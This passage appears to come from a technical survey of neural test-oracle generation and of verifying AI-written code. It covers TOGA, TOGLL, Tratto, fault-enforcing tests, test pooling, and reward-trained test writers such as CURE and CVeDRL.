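TOGA's templates cover 82% of the assertions in a large set of developer-written tests. On test data where the developer's assertion fit a template, TOGA picked that assertion 96% of the time. Its accuracy on all the test data was 69%. Combined with test prefixes from EvoSuite, TOGA found 57 bugs in Defects4J, including 30 that no other method in the evaluation found.

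#### The replication

Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, repeated the Defects4J experiment, found the same 57 bugs, and examined what had exposed each one. In 38 cases, the prefix had crashed the faulty program with an uncaught exception. Assertions exposed 14 bugs, and checks for an expected exception exposed the other five.

On about 223,500 test cases from 25 large Java systems, TOGA chose the wrong type of oracle 24% of the time. When an exception was the right answer, it predicted one in only 19% of cases. When it correctly predicted that a test needed an assertion, it wrote none about 62% of the time. More than 47% of the assertions it wrote were false alarms.

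Many of the false alarms came from guessing numbers. Of 16,059 wrong `assertEquals` assertions, 93% expected either 0 or 1. In one example, a test pushes an item onto an empty stack and checks the size, but TOGA's assertion expects 0. This is a limit of the template approach, since ranking can't help when the right value is not among the candidates.

Hossain and colleagues also injected about 51,000 faults into the systems. They used only prefixes for which TOGA had written a correct assertion, so false alarms did not count against it. Crashes alone revealed about 20,500 faults, and EvoSuite's assertions revealed another 9,814. Adding TOGA's assertions revealed 105 more, an increase of about 0.3%.

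#### How both results can hold

The original count of 57 is consistent with these findings because the two studies measured different things. Two thirds of the 57 bugs needed no assertion, and a Java test fails by default when an exception goes uncaught. However, someone still has to decide whether a crash is a bug, because some methods are supposed to throw an exception on bad input. TOGA's classifier makes that decision, but its 19% success rate on expected exceptions suggests that it does so badly. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies report the bugs that crashes reveal on their own, so that assertions get credit only for the rest.

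The 0.3% is also a harsh measure of TOGA, because EvoSuite derived its assertions from the correct program's output before the researchers injected the faults. That is fair for regression checking, but it can't show how the two tools compare on a bug that was there from the start, where EvoSuite would have recorded the wrong output as expected.

The original experiment had its own advantage, because EvoSuite generated the prefixes from the fixed versions. Liu and colleagues criticized this practice at the ISSTA software testing conference in 2023, since someone looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version. They also argued for comparing TOGA with a trivial baseline that always expects no exception, which would also get credit for the crashes.

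The false alarms are the more serious problem in practice, and a count of bugs found doesn't include them. Suppose a tool like TOGA generates 1,000 assertions for a project, and ten of them expose real faults. At a false-alarm rate of 47%, about 470 would fail on correct code, so a developer would have to investigate 47 false alarms for every real fault. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which developers lost trust in tools with more than 10% false alarms and gradually abandoned them.

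### TOGLL

Hossain and Dwyer (2024), in *TOGLL*, dropped the templates and fine-tuned language models to write the whole oracle. They tried seven code models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The training data came from 110 Java projects, with the oracles EvoSuite had generated for those projects as the target outputs.

They also tried six kinds of input. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on held-out examples from the same projects was as follows:

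| Input | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Test prefix only | 55.4% | 64.4% |
| Prefix and method signature | 75% | 75% |
| Prefix and the whole method | 77% | 76.5% |

Documentation helped by nine points when the model had only the prefix, but it added nothing once the model had the method's signature. This is a little worrying, because documentation is the only input that can show what the method should do when the code is wrong. It may have added nothing because the training answers came from EvoSuite, which got them by running the code. A model trained to reproduce those answers learns to predict what the code does, and the code is a better guide to that than its documentation.

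Larger models did no better than small ones. The final version of TOGLL uses CodeParrot, which has 110 million parameters, and takes the whole method and its documentation as input. On the same 25 systems as the TOGA replication, none of which were in the training data, it produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA and 4.9 times as many correct exception checks. Its oracles killed 1,023 mutants that EvoSuite's did not, about ten times TOGA's number. Overall, TOGLL still detected 17% fewer mutants than EvoSuite. Hossain and Dwyer report that TOGLL also found significantly more real bugs in Defects4J than TOGA did.

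In these figures, an oracle counts as correct if it compiles and passes on the existing code, which the researchers assume is right, so an assertion that exposed a real, undiscovered bug in one of the 25 systems would count as a false alarm. Hossain and Dwyer stress that TOGLL does not write regression oracles, because it never runs the code. But the final version takes the code as input and was trained on oracles that EvoSuite produced by running code, so it may well reproduce a fault in the code it is given. TOGLL's clear gain over TOGA is in the number and variety of assertions usable for regression checking.

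### Tratto

An assertion about one input can catch only the faults that this input triggers. *Tratto* (Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) generates more general checks, called axiomatic oracles. A concrete oracle might require `sum(20,22)` to equal 42, while an axiomatic one requires `sum(a,b)` to equal `a+b` for all `a` and `b`. Tratto also generates preconditions, which define the inputs a method accepts. For example, the documentation of a method in the charting library JFreeChart describes one input as a "series index (zero based)", which Tratto turns into the condition `series >= 0`.

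A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model first decides whether the code and documentation support a check. If they do, a rule-based component lists the next tokens allowed by Java's grammar and the names available at that point. The model picks one, and this repeats until it picks the semicolon that ends the check. The rules are meant to make every finished check compile. They also raised accuracy by six percentage points over a purely neural version.

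Molinelli and colleagues compared Tratto with Jdoctor, an older tool based on hand-written patterns, and with GPT-4, which they prompted with examples and asked to reason step by step. Precision is the share of generated checks that are correct, and recall is the share of reference checks that the tool generated.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tratto | 73% | 72% | 52% |
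| GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 89% |
| Jdoctor | 61% | 62% | 16% |

GPT-4 produced far more of the correct checks than Tratto, but also many wrong and useless ones. For the charting method, it produced the correct precondition along with one stating that an input is either null or not null. Of its 1,213 checks, 552 did not compile. A developer willing to read through the output might prefer GPT-4, but Tratto would work better for an automatic verifier.

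Adding Tratto's checks to EvoSuite's tests raised the mutation score in five of six projects when the tests could otherwise detect only crashes. When the tests also had EvoSuite's regression assertions, Tratto's checks raised the score in three projects and Jdoctor's in none. Tratto is therefore more likely than Jdoctor to improve a good set of regression tests.

Axiomatic oracles are also closer in form to safety properties, because they apply to every input. But their content still has to come from the code and its documentation. If nobody wrote down that `read_note` must never open a file outside the notes folder, Tratto has little to derive that rule from.

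### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

Fine-tuning takes data, computing time and some expertise, so it is only worthwhile if the result beats asking a larger model. AsserT5 matched developers' assertions about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini did, but exact match favours models that have learned the dataset's style. Two more recent theses make this comparison with models anyone can download.

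#### TRACTO

Molinelli (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation*, extended the token-by-token method to ordinary assertions about specific values, in a system called TRACTO. He compared three approaches on 3,448 assertions from tests developers added after 1 September 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. The first was Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA to write a whole assertion at once. The second was TRACTO, which used the same model with the rule-based component. The third was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, without fine-tuning.

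The thesis gives conflicting figures for accuracy. Its abstract reports 33% for the fine-tuned model, 20% for TRACTO and 10% for the untuned model. The results chapter gives exact-match rates of 31.0%, 12.9% and 23.3%, in the same order. In that chapter, 10% is the share of the untuned model's assertions that compiled, so it probably ended up in the abstract by mistake. The detailed figures are safer to use, and by them the small fine-tuned model leads the untuned one by about eight points rather than 23.

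Even the 10% compilation rate probably reflects formatting more than ability. In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, the 32-billion-parameter model's output with the most detailed prompt was identical to the developer's assertion in only 4.5% of cases but contained it in 30.7%. The model often wrote the right assertion with other text around it, and extra text can easily stop a test from compiling. Fine-tuning fixes this problem, but a few lines of code that extract the assertion from the reply might also fix it.

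The benefit of TRACTO's rules is also less clear than the thesis suggests. The rules made the system abandon 43% of its attempts. Of the assertions it finished, 80% compiled, compared with 73% for the fine-tuned model alone. The thesis also reports that more of them passed when run, 59% against 51%. But its project-by-project counts add up to a lower pass rate for TRACTO, 319 out of 911 (35%), than for the fine-tuned model, 626 out of 1,591 (39%). Molinelli calls the work preliminary, and he did not test whether TRACTO's assertions find bugs.

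A small mutation test evaluated assertions from Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. Averaged over four projects, tests with the model's assertions scored 43%, tests with the developers' assertions scored 45%, and tests with no assertions scored 19%. This comparison rests on only 39 generated assertions, because another 40 did not compile or failed and had to be thrown out. One project supplied 27 of the 39, and it was the only one where the model's assertions scored higher than the developers'. In the other three projects, the averages were 31% for the model and 40% for the developers.

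#### CodeT5 against Qwen2.5-Coder

In the bachelor's thesis *Can Small Beat Big?* (Delft University of Technology), Van Leeuwen (2026) applied mutation testing to assertions written by small and larger models. The small models were three sizes of CodeT5, fine-tuned with the same procedure as AsserT5. The larger ones were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which received only instructions. Each model wrote 541 assertions for ten Java projects. The table gives averages over the projects.

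| Source of the assertions | Parameters | Compile | Pass on the original code, if they compile | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 44.0% |
| CodeT5-small, fine-tuned | 60 million | 72% | 51% | 46.2% |
| CodeT5-base, fine-tuned | 220 million | 65% | 54% | 46.1% |
| CodeT5-large, fine-tuned | 770 million | 62% | 53% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 61% | 51% | 45.4% |
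| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 68% | 64% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 77% | 74% | 46.8% |
| Developers | – | – | – | 49.8% |

The scores are close together partly because there was little left to gain. The tests kept their earlier assertions and killed 44.0% of the mutants before any model added to them, and the developers' own assertions raised this by only 5.8 points. CodeT5-small achieved 38% of that improvement and the largest Qwen model 48%. Van Leeuwen recommends CodeT5-small to developers who want an assistant on their own computer, since it needs far less memory than the largest Qwen model and scores only 0.6 points lower.

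That advice is sensible for a developer who checks each suggestion. The case for using CodeT5-small as an automatic verifier is much weaker, because the mutation score ignores false alarms. Van Leeuwen discarded every assertion that failed on the original code before calculating the score. About half of CodeT5-small's assertions that compiled failed, compared with about a quarter for the largest Qwen model. Discarding them is possible only when somebody already knows that the code is correct.

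The larger model's lead in mutation score came mostly from two projects. In one, it correctly gave noon on 1 January 2000 as 2451545.0 in the Julian day count that astronomers use, and this one assertion killed 17 mutants that the CodeT5 models missed. In the other, most of its extra kills came from copying a formula out of the focal method into the assertion. Both kinds of assertion raise the mutation score, but the copied formula would be useless if the method itself were wrong. The Julian date came from outside the code, so it could have exposed an existing fault. Larger models can probably supply more facts of this kind, although this one got only one of the seven Julian date tests right.

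#### What is still missing

In these studies, fine-tuning a small model was still worthwhile compared with using a general-purpose model, mainly because it teaches the model to produce assertions in the right form and to withhold doubtful ones. But the general-purpose models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a frontier model from that year. Molinelli left out OpenAI's models because he could not establish when their training data ended. In his results, prompted models improved quickly with size, with the share of replies containing the developer's assertion rising from about 3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 29% at 32 billion. A current frontier model may therefore have overtaken the small fine-tuned ones, but finding out would require running the assertions from both on correct and faulty code.

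None of these studies deliberately tests its assertion model on AI-written code either. Some of the recent projects in Molinelli's dataset may contain such code, but he does not separate it out. A proper test would generate assertions from AI-written programs with independently confirmed faults. It would also have to control where the documentation comes from, because TOGA and Tratto use documentation as evidence of what a developer intended. If the same AI system wrote both the code and its documentation, the documentation may describe the fault as the intended behaviour.

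## How to check tests written by an AI system, and train a model to write better ones

A model that reads faulty code can write a fault-enforcing test, as in the `readline` example, but it can also write tests that reveal the fault, miss it or are simply wrong. Suppose a shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free, but its shipping function charges five euros for an order of exactly 50. Here are the function and four tests:

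```python
def shipping(total): return 0 if total > 50 else 5    # should be total >= 50
assert shipping(50) == 0    # fault-revealing
assert shipping(50) == 5    # fault-enforcing
assert shipping(80) == 0    # weak
assert shipping(80) == 5    # invalid
```

Charoosaei and colleagues define these four classes by running each test on the faulty code and on a reference version without the fault.

| | Passes on the reference code | Fails on the reference code |
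|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code | Fault-revealing | Invalid |
| Passes on the faulty code | Weak | Fault-enforcing |

Someone who has only the faulty code can tell which row a test belongs to, but not which column. A passing test may be weak or fault-enforcing, and a failing test may be fault-revealing or invalid.

### How often generated tests approve a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 merged pull requests (proposed code changes) from three large Python libraries, SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made 60,780 mutants (deliberately faulty versions) of the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but a test written by a language model could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote a test for each of these mutants without seeing the correct version. The researchers also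 kept tests that still failed after six rounds of revision, which existing tools would have discarded.

| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test required that error. A reviewer could probably catch many such tests by asking whether the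 call should fail.

The table also shows that only 11% to 14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code revealed the fault, so a developer would have to investigate seven to nine failures, on average, to find one that did. The ratio would be worse in practice, because all the code in this experiment contained a fault and most real changes presumably don't.

#### What happens to the tests later

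The researchers then applied each fault to later versions of the project and reran its fault-enforcing test. At the end of the project's history, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others no longer did because a developer had rewritten the faulty code.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers put the fault back into every later version, and a test that passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code will usually keep doing so until somebody changes that code. The result does show that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident, at least over the months the study covers. It can't show how long a real fault would last, because a user might report it.

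In another simulation, faults from many pull requests accumulated in one codebase, with up to 24 present at once. The developers' own tests caught at least 14% to 30% of them. These figures exclude cases where a test failed only with all the faults present and the researchers could not tell which fault was responsible. Including those cases would give at most 34% to 57%.

#### Two choices that affect the results

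The researchers selected faults that each project's tests had already missed, so a low catch rate later on is partly a result of that selection. Before the selection, the same test suites had killed 59% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas.

The generator also had instructions to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. This can turn a test that reveals the fault into a weak test or one that enforces the fault, so the experiment can't separate the model's own tendency to copy the code from the effect of the instructions. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments without that requirement. Their figures are still relevant to anyone using a tool that works this way, but mutants are often simpler than real bugs, and a stronger model might do better.

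### Which inputs help

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports an experiment without that rule. The model could revise a test only to fix compilation errors, so it was not told to make the test agree with the code. The faults were also real mistakes by AI systems. Five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that gave wrong answers but failed no more than half of the reference tests, then chose the hardest to detect for each task.

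The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both. Adding the code to the description reduced the share of faults detected by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. The share was only 1.9 points higher on average with both than with the code alone, and that difference was not statistically significant for any model.

Asking the model to reason step by step, to summarize the code first or to check its own tests did not close the gap. The researchers also asked for the program and then for tests in the same conversation, as people often do with a coding assistant. Detection was 8 to 18 points lower than when the model wrote tests in a new conversation from only the description. The fall from 25% to about 14% mentioned earlier comes from this comparison.

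The description seems to help mainly with the expected values. Other methods produced more tests, and tests written from the description alone did not consistently cover more code. They were also often less likely to trigger the fault by using an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different answers. But when they did trigger it, their expected values were more likely to be correct.

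The tests written from descriptions still missed about three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure how often these tests fail on correct code, so better detection may come with more false alarms. Their tasks also have fairly complete descriptions, which large projects often lack. However, when they made the descriptions vaguer for one of the three collections, descriptions alone still beat the combination of description and code by 11 to 14 points.

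#### Evidence from Java

An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), found the same tendency. Using correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects, the researchers asked four models to judge existing assertions and write new ones. The models were more likely to follow what the code did than what it was supposed to do. They did up to 15.4% better when the tests had names written by developers instead of names generated by EvoSuite. This makes sense, because a developer's name for a test can record an intention that the faulty code does not carry out.

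Another experiment seems to show that giving a model more code helps it write assertions. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave two older models the test prefixes for 36 real Java bugs and asked for the missing assertions. With the prefix alone, 40.7% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Adding the buggy method barely changed this figure (40.4%), but adding the whole buggy class raised it to 53.6%.

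Adding the buggy code may have helped mostly with writing valid Java, and it may have made the expected values worse. The share of tests that compiled rose from 49.4% with the prefix alone to 59.2% with the method and 76.3% with the class. If the accuracy figures count tests that don't compile as failures, as they appear to, about 83% of the compiled tests succeeded with the prefix alone, compared with 68% with the method and 70% with the class.

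#### Writing the oracle from a requirement

A method's signature, which gives its name, inputs and output type but not its body, can give a model much of what it needs to write a valid test. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) gave five models the signature and a requirement in plain English, and asked each to write an oracle, which is code that computes the expected result. On ten bugs from one Java library, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' oracle in 89% of cases and with the actual implementation in 86%. Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the implementation.

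This is encouraging but very preliminary. Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after reading the bug fix, so it described exactly the behaviour that mattered. A customer's requirement would often leave that out. The library is also well known, so the corrected code may have been in the models' pretraining data.

Together, these results favour giving the model the specification and signatures, but withholding the function body while the model decides the expected output. The body can still help with choosing inputs, since it shows which branches and boundaries need testing. In the shipping example, the code shows that 50 is worth trying, but what an order of 50 should cost has to come from the shop's rule.

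### How to use tests that may be wrong

Tests written from a good description can still be wrong, and the more tests there are, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Suppose a model writes ten tests, and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a correct program fails every wrong test, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A verifier that required all ten passes would reject a correct program about 65% of the time.

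Counting how many tests each program passes is a better way to pool the results. The correct program passes nine on average, and 99% of the time it passes at least seven. A wrong program with a 50% chance of passing each test passes at least seven only 17% of the time. Best-of-N selection needs no threshold, because the verifier can keep whichever candidate passes the most tests.

Programs with subtle faults are harder to tell apart from correct ones this way. A program that fails on one input in ten would pass about 8.1 of the ten tests on average, close to the correct program's nine. If no test triggers the fault, the two programs get the same score.

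#### Agreement between programs and tests

CodeT, a method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also counts how many programs agree with each other. A model writes many programs and many tests for the same task, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. It then picks a program from the group with the highest product. The idea is that wrong programs and wrong tests should rarely agree, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong.

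Wrong programs and wrong tests can agree when they share a mistake. Suppose a model writes 100 shipping functions and ten tests for an order of exactly 50 euros, and it usually misreads "50 or more" as "more than 50". If 70 programs and seven tests follow the misreading, multiplying programs by tests gives the wrong group a score of 70 × 7 = 490 and the correct group a score of 30 × 3 = 90. The wrong group scores higher because the misreading is more common. This is a particular risk when one model writes both the code and the tests, since it may well make the same mistake in both.

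Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when simply counting passes is reliable. Let p be the probability that a test is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Assume also that a correct program passes every right test and no wrong ones. The correct program's average lead per test is then

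μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, the chance that the correct program outscores the wrong one approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. With p = 0.7, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, μ is 0.39. In the shipping example, only three tests in ten are right, and the wrong programs fail all the right tests and pass all the wrong ones. This means p = 0.3, a = 0 and b = 1, so μ is −0.4. When μ is negative, adding more tests of the same kind makes it more likely that a wrong program is chosen.

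Wang and colleagues warn that counting can fail when tests are inaccurate, when the task is ambiguous or when the answer has only two possible values. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a wrong program and a wrong test can easily agree. The formula also treats tests as independent, but a single misreading of the task can make them all wrong.

Pooling often works well on standard programming problems. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose among 200 candidate programs using up to 100 generated tests. Adding tests consistently led to better choices, especially on hard problems. Adding candidates didn't always help, and in one setting accuracy fell as their number grew. A larger pool of candidates also contains more wrong programs that happen to pass wrong tests.

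Ma and colleagues also compared CodeT with simple counting, using Llama 3.1 70B to write the tests for both. Llama 3 8B wrote the candidate solutions to problems from HumanEval Plus, a set of short Python tasks. A randomly chosen candidate was correct 53.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for CodeT's choice and 72.0% for the choice by counting. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, the gains over random choice were only 0.6 percentage points for CodeT and 1.3 for counting.

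### Training a model to write tests

Better tests make pooling more effective, and a team can train a model to write them by fine-tuning it on good examples or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several tests, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes tests with higher rewards more likely. Both methods require a way to identify good tests.

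#### Supervised fine-tuning: CodeRM and UTGen

Ma and colleagues built CodeRM by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on tests that the larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote for problems with a reference solution. They ran each test on that solution to filter out invalid and fault-enforcing tests, and had the larger model repair many of the wrong ones. They then removed weak tests, meaning those that failed to reject incorrect programs written by a weaker model.

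The small model chose among candidate programs about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model that generated its training data. Using CodeRM's tests to choose programs raised accuracy on HumanEval Plus from 53.6% to 72.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 83.0% to 86.4% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini gained less partly because a random choice among its programs was already right more often.

CodeRM is trained on problems paired with correct solutions, but in use its input is a problem and a candidate program that may be wrong. This difference is a possible weakness. The model could learn to take its expected values from the code it is given, and would then write fault-enforcing tests when the candidate is wrong.

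An unusual test input is more likely to expose a fault, but its correct output is harder to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) describes UTGen, a method that addresses this conflict. According to Wang and colleagues, UTGen trains a model on tests made from reference solutions and altered copies of them. For Qwen2.5 32B, this raised the share of tests that both exposed a fault and gave the correct output by 5.3 percentage points compared with prompting the model for such tests.

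Prasad and colleagues also gave the tests to models that were debugging faulty programs. On a set of hard faults, Llama 3 8B produced correct programs 28.8% of the time with UTGen's tests, 22.9% with prompted tests and 11.8% with none. On an easier set, the success rate was 53.8% with UTGen's tests and 51.9% with randomly generated tests. Training seems to help mainly when faults are hard to trigger.

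#### Reinforcement learning: CVeDRL

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model. Their ground truth is a set of solutions from the CodeRM dataset that they assume to be correct. The reward has two parts. The model gets 1 point if its test has the required format and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the format is right, the program runs the test on the solution and adds one of these amounts:

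| Result of running the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| The test crashes | −2 |
| An assertion fails | −1 − (1 − D) |
| The test passes | R × (1 + D) |

D is a number from 0 to 1 for how difficult the solution's code is to understand and maintain. A failure on difficult code therefore costs less, and a pass earns more. R depends on branch coverage c, the share of the code's branches that the test runs:

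R = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

The constant α controls how much extra reward the last branches bring. With α = 3, for example, a test that covers 80% of the branches gets R = 0.53, while one that covers all of them gets R = 1. This rewards the model for finding inputs that reach rare branches.

However, none of these terms requires a test to fail on a wrong program. A test that checks orders of 80 and 20 euros passes on the correct version of `shipping` and covers both branches, so it earns the full reward. It would still miss the fault at 50. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not reliably distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and suggest using mutants in future work.

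The results also show that the share of tests that pass on correct code is a poor guide to how useful the tests are. The last column of this table gives the accuracy on HumanEval Plus of the programs chosen from Llama 3 8B's candidates.

| Model writing the tests | Tests that pass on correct code | Assertions per test | Accuracy of the chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before training | 34.5% | 4.4 | 55.8% |
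| CVeDRL 0.6B | 85.9% | 2.4 | 72.1% |
| CodeRM 8B | 32.8% | 7.2 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.3% | 8.2 | 70.6% |

Two thirds of CodeRM's tests were wrong, but they worked as well as CVeDRL's for choosing among candidate programs. A wrong test does little harm here if it fails nearly every candidate, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. The untrained 0.6B model's tests had about the same pass rate as CodeRM's, but they crashed far more often and covered fewer branches. Choosing programs with them was barely better than choosing at random.

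CodeRM's tests also contain more assertions, so each test has more chances to fail. If the assertions in a test are independent and all of them must hold, CodeRM's pass rate of 32.8% corresponds to roughly 86% correct assertions, and CVeDRL's 85.9% to roughly 94%. CVeDRL is still better on this measure, but by a much smaller margin. Its clearest advantage is efficiency, since its selection accuracy levels off at about ten tests.

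#### Reinforcement learning: CURE

The CURE method of Wang and colleagues trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests from the task description, so it never bases a test on a candidate program. Every program then runs on all the generated tests and on a set of existing tests that the researchers treat as ground truth. A program counts as correct if it passes all the existing tests, so CURE needs trustworthy existing tests but no reference solution.

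The program-writing reward is the number of existing tests a program passes. The test-writing reward comes from estimating μ for each test. If a test passes on every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If it fails on any correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. With ten wrong programs that all behave alike, the four classes of test would score as follows:

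| Class of test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | +10 |
| Weak | 0 |
| Invalid | 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | −10 |

CURE's reward treats fault-enforcing tests as the worst kind, which is right when tests are used to select programs, because these tests favour wrong programs over correct ones. Wang and colleagues compared this reward with a simpler one that only checks whether a test passes on all correct programs. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. Under CURE's reward, these figures fell to 36.5% and 9.1%.

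The researchers trained the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 4,500 contest problems. On average across five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 37.8 points for tests, 5.3 points for a single program and 9.0 points for the best of 16 programs. Some of the 9.0-point gain must come from better programs, so not all of it reflects better verification.

A cleaner comparison changes only the tests and keeps the model that writes the programs fixed. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, replacing its own tests with those of a CURE-trained 4-billion-parameter model raised best-of-16 accuracy by 5.5 points on average. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was only 1.8 points. So tests from a second model can help, but even this comparison doesn't show how independent the two models' mistakes were.

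### Accepting a test when there is no reference solution

All four training methods start with solutions or tests that somebody already trusts. A developer who has just received new code from an AI system usually has neither, but can still check its tests in a sensible order:

1. Generate the tests in a fresh conversation from the task description and the function signatures. Use the code only to find inputs worth testing.
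2. For each test, ask where the expected value comes from. Accept a written requirement, a calculation by hand or an independent source. If the only support is the code's own output, keep the test for regression checking at most, and don't count it as evidence that the code is correct.
3. Run the test. If it fails, compare the expected value with the requirement before changing anything, and don't let a tool repair or delete the test automatically.
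4. If it passes, look closely at any exception it expects. Then make a small change to the code and see whether the test notices. A test that notices no relevant change is probably weak. One that does notice may still be wrong, since `shipping(50) == 5` fails as soon as somebody changes `>` to the correct `>=`.
5. If there are too many tests to read, pool their results to rank candidate programs, preferably with tests from more than one model. Have a person settle the cases where the tests disagree, and check a sample where they agree, because a shared misreading produces no disagreement.
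6. Write separate tests for security requirements, since a task description seldom says what an attacker must not be able to do.

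## How to train a model to score code without running it

To check a program by running it, you need good tests, the right versions of its libraries and an isolated place to run it. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered 64,689 tasks from 358 Python projects on GitHub, but prepared working environments for only 11 of the projects. Preparing them took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and produced 2,438 usable tasks.

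An execution-free scorer avoids this cost when somebody uses it, but not while somebody is building its training data:

1. Collect tasks that already have trustworthy tests.
2. Have language models write many candidate programs for each task.
3. Run each program once and record its pass rate, the share of the tests it passes.
4. Train a model to predict these results from the task description and the program's text.

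The trained scorer can then judge programs for tasks that have no tests or working environment. However, its training labels are only as accurate as the tests that produced them. If none of the tests for the shipping function included an order of exactly 50 euros, the scorer would learn to treat the faulty version as correct.

Inala, Wang and colleagues used this approach for CodeRanker in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022). Their model learned to predict whether and how a program would fail, for instance by crashing or returning a wrong answer. LEVER, which Ni, Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2023, falls between scoring code without running it and testing it. Its verifier takes both the program and the result of running it as input, so it needs a working environment but no test containing the right answer.

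### What the scorer outputs

The simplest scorer is a yes/no classifier. It reads the task and the program, and training teaches it to produce the token YES for correct programs and NO for the rest. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss as for assertions, applied to a single token. The probabilities of the two tokens also give a score between 0 and 1:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A user can rank candidates by this score or accept only those above a threshold.

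A scalar reward model outputs a number r directly, and it often learns from pairs of programs in which one is known to be better. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that program A is better than program B:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

loss = −log P(A is better than B), when A really is the better program

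Suppose the model scores the correct shipping function at 1.2 and the faulty one at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the better program's score relative to the other's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 by itself doesn't show whether a program is correct. This is fine for best-of-N selection, but accepting or rejecting a single program requires a threshold chosen using programs with known results. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) reviews verifiers for coding agents and lists only one that uses the Bradley-Terry loss. Most learn by predicting the next token, as the yes/no classifier does.

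A reasoning verifier writes an analysis of the code before giving its verdict. The analysis may take thousands of tokens, which makes the verifier much slower and more expensive to use. A person can read the analysis, but it may not be the real cause of the verdict, since several studies of language models have found that the final answer does not always follow from the written reasoning.

### Choosing the correct program from a list

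Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared ways of training reasoning verifiers in a controlled setting. They started with 4,903 programming contest problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of the known correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of the known wrong ones. They had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, then ran each solution to get its pass rate.

They then made lists of two to five programs. All the programs in a list come from the same model and have different pass rates, and exactly one passes every test. The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in easy lists and 70% to 90% in hard lists.

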